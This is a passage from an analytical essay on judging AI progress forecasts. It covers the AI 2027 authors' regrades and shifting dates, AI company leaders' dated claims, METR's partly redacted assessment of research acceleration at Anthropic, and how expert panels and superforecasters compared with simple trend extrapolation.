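A deeper problem with the pace measure is that a grader can calculate a pace whatever happens, and so can treat a missed prediction as the same scenario happening more slowly. The calculation assumes that events will keep following the scenario, much as the margin of error at Parkfield assumed that the straight line was right. Revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 are weak evidence of whether AI research will later speed itself up enough to produce superintelligence within a year. A pace below some stated level, or a milestone still missing by a stated date, should count as failure.

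### The August regrade

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the grading that used newer data to estimate the pace at about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged.

This doesn't mean progress sped up by that much, because the authors had changed the list. They had removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed coding score, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Suppose six measures have paces of 20, 60, 70, 70, 80 and 90 percent. Their average is 65 percent. Dropping the lowest raises it to 74 percent, even though no measure has sped up. There are good reasons to retire old predictions when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but they should stay in when judging the scenario's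 accuracy, and a regrade should report the result with and without them.

The authors' biggest miss in August was on a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but people who work on AI are badly placed to judge this from their own experience. Kokotajlo agreed that readers without other evidence should trust the chosen measure over the authors' impressions. The authors still counted the miss against themselves in the grade.

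Measures for late 2026 diverge even more widely. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, partly because of the pace of 70 to 90 percent, but that figure is the authors' own grade, so it isn't independent support. Todd also says that an 80 percent time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 seemed on track. The central curve behind the authors' 104 percent figure reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by then. If Todd is right, the curve will be too high by a factor of about 20. The scenario would therefore look too cautious if graded only on revenue and far too fast if graded only on horizons, though METR's tasks become a less reliable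 measure when horizons get that long.

### How the authors' dates moved

The authors' median forecasts moved later during 2025, which Kokotajlo attributed to better forecasting models and slightly slower progress than expected. The medians moved earlier again in 2026. By then the authors were forecasting the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

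| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | About a year and a half earlier |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the April change. According to FutureSearch, METR's horizons were doubling every four months instead of the five and a half the authors had assumed, and a new Anthropic model had so impressed Kokotajlo that he lowered the ability he thought an automated coder would need. Others can check the measured doubling time, but the lower requirement is a judgement. At four months per doubling, each halving of the required horizon brings the date four months closer.

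A good forecaster should change a forecast when evidence arrives. But revisions protect a claim from being tested if each new date replaces the old one and nobody scores the old one. The event can then always be a few years off, and the forecaster is never wrong. A forecaster whose revisions always go in the same direction is also learning too slowly, because anyone could have predicted the next revision. The AI 2027 authors do well on both counts. Their old forecasts are still public, they have graded many of their predictions, and their dates have moved both ways. They would do better still if they said beforehand how much a given result would move the date. Without that, readers can't tell how much of each revision came from the data and how much from their mood at the time.

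In August the authors changed their main method to give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coders, because nobody could say which time horizon amounted to an automated coder. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling took five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

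This replaces one uncertainty with another, since nobody knows the present uplift very well either. A METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low, and an internal survey at Anthropic had averaged 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

Methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates in August, which encouraged the authors and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted they might still have been biased.

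### The November update

That confidence lasted less than three months. In early November METR published an assessment of progress inside Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

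On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50 percent chance of one before 2029. In November they also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

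They admitted that the result was unlikely under their own model. Even the August version with the fastest progress had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4 percent. On the log score, that forecast incurs a penalty of at least 3.2, compared with 0.69 for a 50 percent forecast. The failure isn't certain, because the true acceleration could be near the bottom of METR's range. But if the estimate is right, the model was far too cautious, and the authors said so within days.

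One of their new methods kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Discarding the mismatches is the correct way to learn from evidence if the model is sound, but fewer than 4 in 100 simulated futures matched, which is also a reason to doubt the model. The authors looked for the cause of the failure and reached no strong conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations, which depend less on the old model, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

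Others thought they had moved too far. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR had measured only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence later usually think other things will hold it back, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields. This is a good objection to the 35 to 65 percent figure, but a much weaker one to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

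It may be hard to tell who was right even after 2027. The authors define both the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher by what a company would prefer if forced to choose between people and AI. Companies don't have to choose, and one that did might not tell the public. The definitions have also changed since 2025, from a superhuman coder to an automated coder to a superhuman researcher, so the successive dates don't all refer to the same event. An observable substitute, such as the share of a company's research projects that AI completes without human help, would be less exact but much easier to judge.

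### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In August the authors also said that their dates would apply only if AI development went as fast as was technically feasible. Their earlier supporting documents implied that they had allowed for government intervention and other delays, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. The earlier medians are hard to score because the forecasters were not all answering the same question.

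A conditional forecast is legitimate, and useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down. Others can score it like any other forecast, but only if its condition holds.

It is hard to tell whether the condition held. Slow permits, scarce chips and safety tests always keep AI development from going as fast as it could, and after a miss a forecaster could point to any of these. The November wording, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", is better because it excludes ordinary delays, but it leaves "substantial" undefined. A checkable version might say that the forecast is void if a law or an agreement between the leading companies stops them from training larger models for at least three months before the deadline, and name someone outside the project to decide whether that happened.

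The rule must also void successes, even though a milestone that arrives despite a slowdown would presumably have arrived without one. If a slowdown excluded misses but still counted hits, it could only improve the forecaster's record. Another bias is harder to remove. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly, so the forecasts that remain in force will tend to come from periods of slower progress. Even a well-calibrated forecaster could then appear to have overestimated progress.

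Estimating the overall chance of the milestone takes two more numbers, the chance of a slowdown and the chance of the milestone if one occurs. The two cases are then weighted by their probabilities, as with the rival models at Parkfield. If the chance of the milestone is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall chance is 35 percent. The authors thought it more informative to leave out the likelihood of a slowdown. But a headline could then quote the 60 percent forecast without its condition, and readers would take it for the overall chance. Publishing all three numbers would prevent that. If a slowdown occurred and voided the main forecast, at least the probability given for the slowdown could still be scored.

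## Dated claims by AI companies and who decides whether they came true

*AI 2027* gave numbers that others could check, and its authors then graded their own forecasts in public. The heads of AI companies make much shorter claims to larger audiences, and their companies usually hold the data needed to judge those claims.

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made three such claims in one interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set two deadlines in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In November 2026, International Business Times UK reports, Elon Musk said that his forthcoming model Grok 5 would pass Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

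| Claim | Speaker and date | Deadline | Stated probability | Named judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90 percent of the code | Amodei, March 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | None | None | Depends on whose code |
| AI may write essentially all of it | Amodei, March 2025 | March 2026 | None | None | Cannot fail, because of "may" |
| AI matches Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Amodei, March 2025 | 2027 to 2029 | 70 to 80% | None | Open |
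| Automated research intern | Altman, October 2025 | September 2026 | None | None | OpenAI declared it met |
| Automated AI researcher | Altman, October 2025 | March 2028 | None | None | Open |
| Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 | Musk, November 2026 | Early 2027 | None | None | Open |

All six claims have a date, which many predictions about AI lack. Only one has a probability, and nobody has said how to test that claim.

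Musk's claim doesn't specify a test. Suppose Grok 5 is exactly as good as Opus 5.5, and ten independent benchmarks are each equally likely to put either model ahead. Grok 5 would then have a 99.9 percent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of leading on at least one, so a company that chose the benchmark afterwards could almost always announce success. It is also unclear whether a late release of Grok 5 would make the claim false or void.

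### Ninety percent of whose code

Amodei said of coding, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", where "there" was a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He did not say whether he meant Anthropic's code, the code at technology companies, or all the code in the world. Fortune (2025) took the widest reading, "all the code produced". In one caption, it also dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast and stated that AI would be writing all code.

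Amodei has since said that the 90 percent claim came true at Anthropic and some other companies. It almost certainly failed on Fortune's reading, because most of the world's programmers were not working that way by September 2025. Both verdicts can be honest, and Amodei's wording doesn't determine which is right. The VAN group's critics had the same trouble judging its predictions, because the tolerances varied from one table to another.

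Amodei later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a broad trend, but it is at least twice the six months he had allowed for the coding claim. A forecaster who applied it to that claim could hardly have been wrong.

The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. If programmers write 1,000 lines a week and an AI system adds 9,000 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI is writing 90 percent of the code without having replaced any of the programmers' lines. Fortune wrote that the prediction could "kill thousands of jobs", but Amodei had said in the same answer that programmers would still have to specify the design, check how the code fits with other code and judge whether it is secure. He expected programmers to become more productive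 while such tasks remained, but he also expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

### A version that could be scored

A precise version of the claim has to specify which code it counts, and Anthropic's own code is the easiest to measure. The figures in this version are illustrative, since only Amodei could have given his own probability.

| Part of the forecast | Possible wording |
|---|---|
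| Code | Lines added to the main version of Anthropic's own software from 11 August to 10 September 2025, leaving out copied libraries |
| "Written by AI" | A model produced the final text of the line; if a person later rewrote it, it counts as human |
| Data source | Version-control records matched with the logs of coding tools |
| Pass mark | At least 90 percent in a random sample of 1,000 lines |
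| Probability | 75 percent |
| Judge | An outside auditor, named in March 2025, who publishes the result by the end of October |
| Baseline | The rise in AI's share over the previous six months, continued for another six |

The sample can be off by about two percentage points either way, or more if many lines come from the same piece of work. If the true share is 89 percent, the sample might show 90. So a rule set beforehand should make the sample's result final, to prevent an argument later.

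How impressive a success would be depends most on the baseline. Suppose AI's share had risen from 30 to 50 percent in the six months before the interview. At that rate it would reach 70 percent by September, so a forecast of 90 would have been bold. If the share was already 85 percent in March, the same forecast would have been nearly safe. The audience, unlike Anthropic, had no way to find out which case was closer to the truth.

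With a 75 percent forecast, Amodei would get a Brier score of 0.06 for a success and 0.56 for a failure. A single pass mark is crude, though, because a share of 89 percent would score as badly as a share of 20 percent. He could also have given probabilities that the share would pass 50 percent and 75 percent, and the auditor could have scored all three forecasts.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of having an automated research intern by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out, OpenAI had chosen the target, defined it and judged its own success.

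The verdict may still be right, but the definition leaves out how often the system has to succeed and how much direction people may give it. A system that finished one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, would arguably meet the definition.

Much of OpenAI's evidence concerned how heavily its staff used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. Agents were also working 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday. eWeek notes that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends all night on a task and fails still adds to the total.

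The more relevant evidence came from an AI classifier that OpenAI used to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks were much shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

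In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a 79 percent success rate for monitoring training runs and a 75 percent failure rate for writing the complex code that runs finished models.

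These figures are compatible with the September announcement, but only because the definition allows human direction. Suppose a three-day task consists of eight three-hour pieces. If an agent completes each piece 46 percent of the time and nobody helps, it completes all eight only 0.46⁸, or 0.2 percent, of the time. This estimate is too low, since a good agent can notice and fix its mistakes. But if a person repairs each failed piece, the whole task will nearly always be finished. The phrase "under human direction" therefore covers systems ranging from nearly useless to excellent.

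OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the weak results along with the strong ones, and for describing its measurements as preliminary. It still has time to define its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, more precisely. The odds of unaided success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose by a factor of 2.85 in the seven months from March to October. If they keep rising at that rate, the success rate will reach about 92 percent by March 2028. A worthwhile target would have to be harder to reach than that baseline, for instance a specific success rate on tasks lasting several weeks, and an outside judge would decide whether OpenAI had met it.

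### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Counting how many of a forecaster's past claims came true might get round these problems. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues, allows such a count because it ends with predictions for the coming year and returns to them in the next edition. Of 69 forecasts, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. The hit rate was 48 percent, or 67 percent including partial hits.

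Neither figure shows whether the forecasters have any skill. If a well-informed reader would have given each event a 50 percent chance, we would expect 34 or 35 hits, so the actual 33 is ordinary. If the reader would have given each a 20 percent chance, we would expect only about 14, and the probability of 33 or more by luck would be less than one in a million.

Without stated probabilities, nobody can check the calibration either. Of the 56 forecasts with a clear result, 59 percent came true. Giving each one a 60 percent probability would have produced an average Brier score of 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. Giving each one 90 percent would have produced 0.34, much worse. Publishing the misses is still a good practice that few company leaders follow.

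Sceptics' claims need the same treatment, and some have failed clearly. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. LeCun thought that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this, because no text explains something so obvious. By 2023 OpenAI's models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object. A claim that something will never happen needs no deadline, because one success refutes it. LeCun's defenders can reply that a correct answer is not the same as understanding, but they would then have to specify in advance what a model could do to show understanding.

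Cautious forecasts can miss too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR then estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Greenblatt's estimate was far less confident than LeCun's claim, and its upper end reaches the bottom of METR's plausible range. To score it, we would need to know how much probability he had put outside his range.

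### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR's estimate comes from the most thorough outside check yet of a company's claims about its own research, and it shows the limits of such a check when the company decides what to publish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

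The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In Anthropic's version, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied Anthropic's other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. As at Parkfield, the published interval was too narrow because it left out uncertainty about the statistical model. Including AI models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4.

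METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of what might slow research down. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

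The gap matters most for the question of what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

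If AI doubles effective labour and the computing power for experiments also doubles, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so it accounts for less than half of the increase. METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but experiments are a separate use. The internal data might settle the disagreement, but outsiders can only argue about which model is more plausible.

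Other evidence is weaker than it seems. In informal Slack polls, staff voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that researchers would need to be roughly 10 times as fast for overall progress to double, and thought the two figures matched surprisingly well. But Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, called the calculation very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

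### A factor of two, rounded down

An earlier report by Anthropic shows why someone should compare the public wording with the private evidence. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. In that version, the company also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

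The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But two was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, and a reader would reasonably have taken "not yet" to mean the company was clearly below it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

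### A threshold met on expectation

Under the policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended version of 10 November, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", and not on what it had observed from current models. In a document published a day earlier, Anthropic said that its newest released model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

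The two statements are consistent, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Basing a safety rule on expectation is also sensible, because a company that waited until it had measured the doubling would take precautions too late.

Taking a precaution because something is expected is not evidence that it has happened. Anthropic in effect declared an alarm, and like any alarm it should have a stated size and period. In its published wording, Anthropic doesn't specify how probable the doubling has to be before the company "expects" it, or by when it would happen. At L'Aquila and in California, a chance of a few percent would have justified some precautions, and a 50 percent chance much stronger ones. Anthropic could say, for example, that it gives an 80 percent chance that its index will rise at least twice as fast over the next six months as it did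 before October 2025, and that METR will publish the result.

Anthropic's incentives are unclear. Reaching a safety threshold may bring new restrictions and worry regulators, but the announcement appeared in a prospectus, and investors may read it as a sign that the company's models are improving quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes an earlier amendment that set new text on AI safety alongside the quarter's revenue and losses. Outsiders can't safely assume that the claim is either reluctant or self-serving, which is another reason to want the numbers behind it.

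### The companies' reasons for secrecy

In November, a committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that they protected commercially sensitive information that could also speed up other AI developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, had publicly given the same reasons a month earlier. OpenAI also says it has to balance openness about its research against security and protecting proprietary information.

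The reasons are believable, since a description of which techniques sped up research the most would be valuable to a competitor, and people who fear a race between AI companies should not want it to spread. But a company could use the same argument to withhold evidence that embarrasses it, and readers have no way to tell the difference. METR also admitted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, so its independence depends partly on the goodwill of the companies it assesses. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed that person's work.

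Some of the evidence could become public later without helping rivals much. According to METR, the material Anthropic shared included forecasts of a future model's metrics. Anthropic could leave a sealed copy of such forecasts with METR or a government institute, much as earthquake modellers left their code with a testing centre. Once the model had been on sale for a few months, the holder could publish the forecasts beside the measured results. If some technical details were still sensitive, it could publish only the predicted scores, probabilities and dates.

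## Expert panels compared with simple extrapolation

Company leaders have products to sell, and *AI 2027* had five authors with largely similar outlooks. Forecasts from a large, mixed group should depend less on any one person's hopes or fears, especially if the organisers write the rules beforehand and reward accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, collected such forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

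*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Over four months, participants made forecasts and debated them in four stages. The incentives encouraged accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

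### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
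| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, but both expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

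The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### Two rules that need no expertise

The institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, a no-change rule that assumes things will stay as they are and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change. Individual superforecasters and experts easily outperformed educated members of the public but did not beat either rule. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

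These results do not show that the simple rules forecast AI well. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur, or quantities that change slowly. On the olympiad question, the no-change rule would have failed completely, because no AI system had reached gold-medal level in 2022.

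An invented example shows how a combined score can hide this. Suppose 36 questions ask about disasters that do not happen and two ask about AI milestones that do. The no-change rule gives every event zero probability, so its average Brier score is 2/38, or 0.053. A forecaster who gives each disaster 25 percent and each milestone 60 percent scores 0.068, which is worse, even though the rule is as wrong as possible about AI. Finding out who understands AI would require scoring the AI questions separately, and four are too few to support a firm conclusion.

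The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. Unlike the company claims about automated researchers, this question has an outside judge, though one person's opinion is an odd thing to forecast.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

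A later survey came closer to testing AI forecasts on their own. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter, asked readers to forecast the values of several measures at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below compares the median forecast with the no-change rule.

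| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Closer than no change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Yes, narrowly |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Yes |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Yes |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | Yes |
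| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Yes |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | No |

The median forecast beat the no-change rule on six of seven measures. That rule is easy to beat on AI benchmarks, because scores rarely stay the same for a year. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected a gain of 16 points, but the actual gain was nine. Some had reasoned that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve, which is often true.

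On Cybench, forecasters expected 27 points, but the actual figure was 47. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters ignored the existing trend and judged the benchmark to be hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. Simple extrapolation might have been more accurate here than that argument.

The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because the survey gave people an out-of-date starting figure, from August 2024 in OpenAI's case. The companies' combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting point would have removed only part of the error.

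Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents overestimated public concern about AI, as *AI 2027* later did. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so the survey gave little reason to prefer either group's dates.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category, which can happen with any forecast that depends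 on a company's own rating scale.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a panel that surveys the same people about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

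People who agree to join a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who answered the first survey, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14 percent of those invited. Only 8 percent worked at leading AI companies, compared with 18 percent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for these differences, and the results hardly changed. Weighting can correct only for traits the organisers recorded.

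The panel's rules are much more detailed than those of earlier AI surveys, but some questions ask what the panel itself will think. One asked whether panelists in 2030 would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported the answers, and the institute revised its report. A panelist may be certain that progress will be rapid and still expect only 30 percent of colleagues to choose "rapid", so the 30 percent should not be read as that panelist's probability of rapid progress.

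### How the panel's answers moved

In the first survey, respondents rated how much AI would matter by 2040. On the scale, 7 meant a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The eighth survey repeated the question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, compares the answers of people who took part both times.

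| Group | Mean level, mid-2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their answers about twice as much as the experts did, and the gap between the two groups halved. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. We won't know which group is right until the question resolves in 2040.

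The same survey included a question on whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and, if it happened, a median date of 2050. Because that date is conditional, the typical expert gave AGI by 2050 a chance of roughly 40 percent, half of 80 percent.

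Some of the panel's short-range forecasts already look too low. In the fourth survey, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved only one each but three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck can change a score substantially. But the panel was forecasting the best score, so its forecast for 2026 was still much too low.

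The eighth survey also asked experts to forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

If horizons double every seven months, as they had on average since 2019, 1.5 hours in April becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the experts' median. If they double every four months, closer to the recent pace, it becomes 6.4 hours. Todd later judged six hours to be on track.

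The experts also predicted that the first eight-hour horizon would come in 2030, although even the slower trend reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Their two median forecasts imply that each doubling after 2026 will take at least two and a half years. They may be right, but they were predicting a sharp slowdown, which a reader who saw only the two medians would not notice.

Later surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute focus on the consequences of AI. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and threats to democracy, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers possible gains such as longer lives.

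### The Riemann hypothesis and the 60 percent forecast

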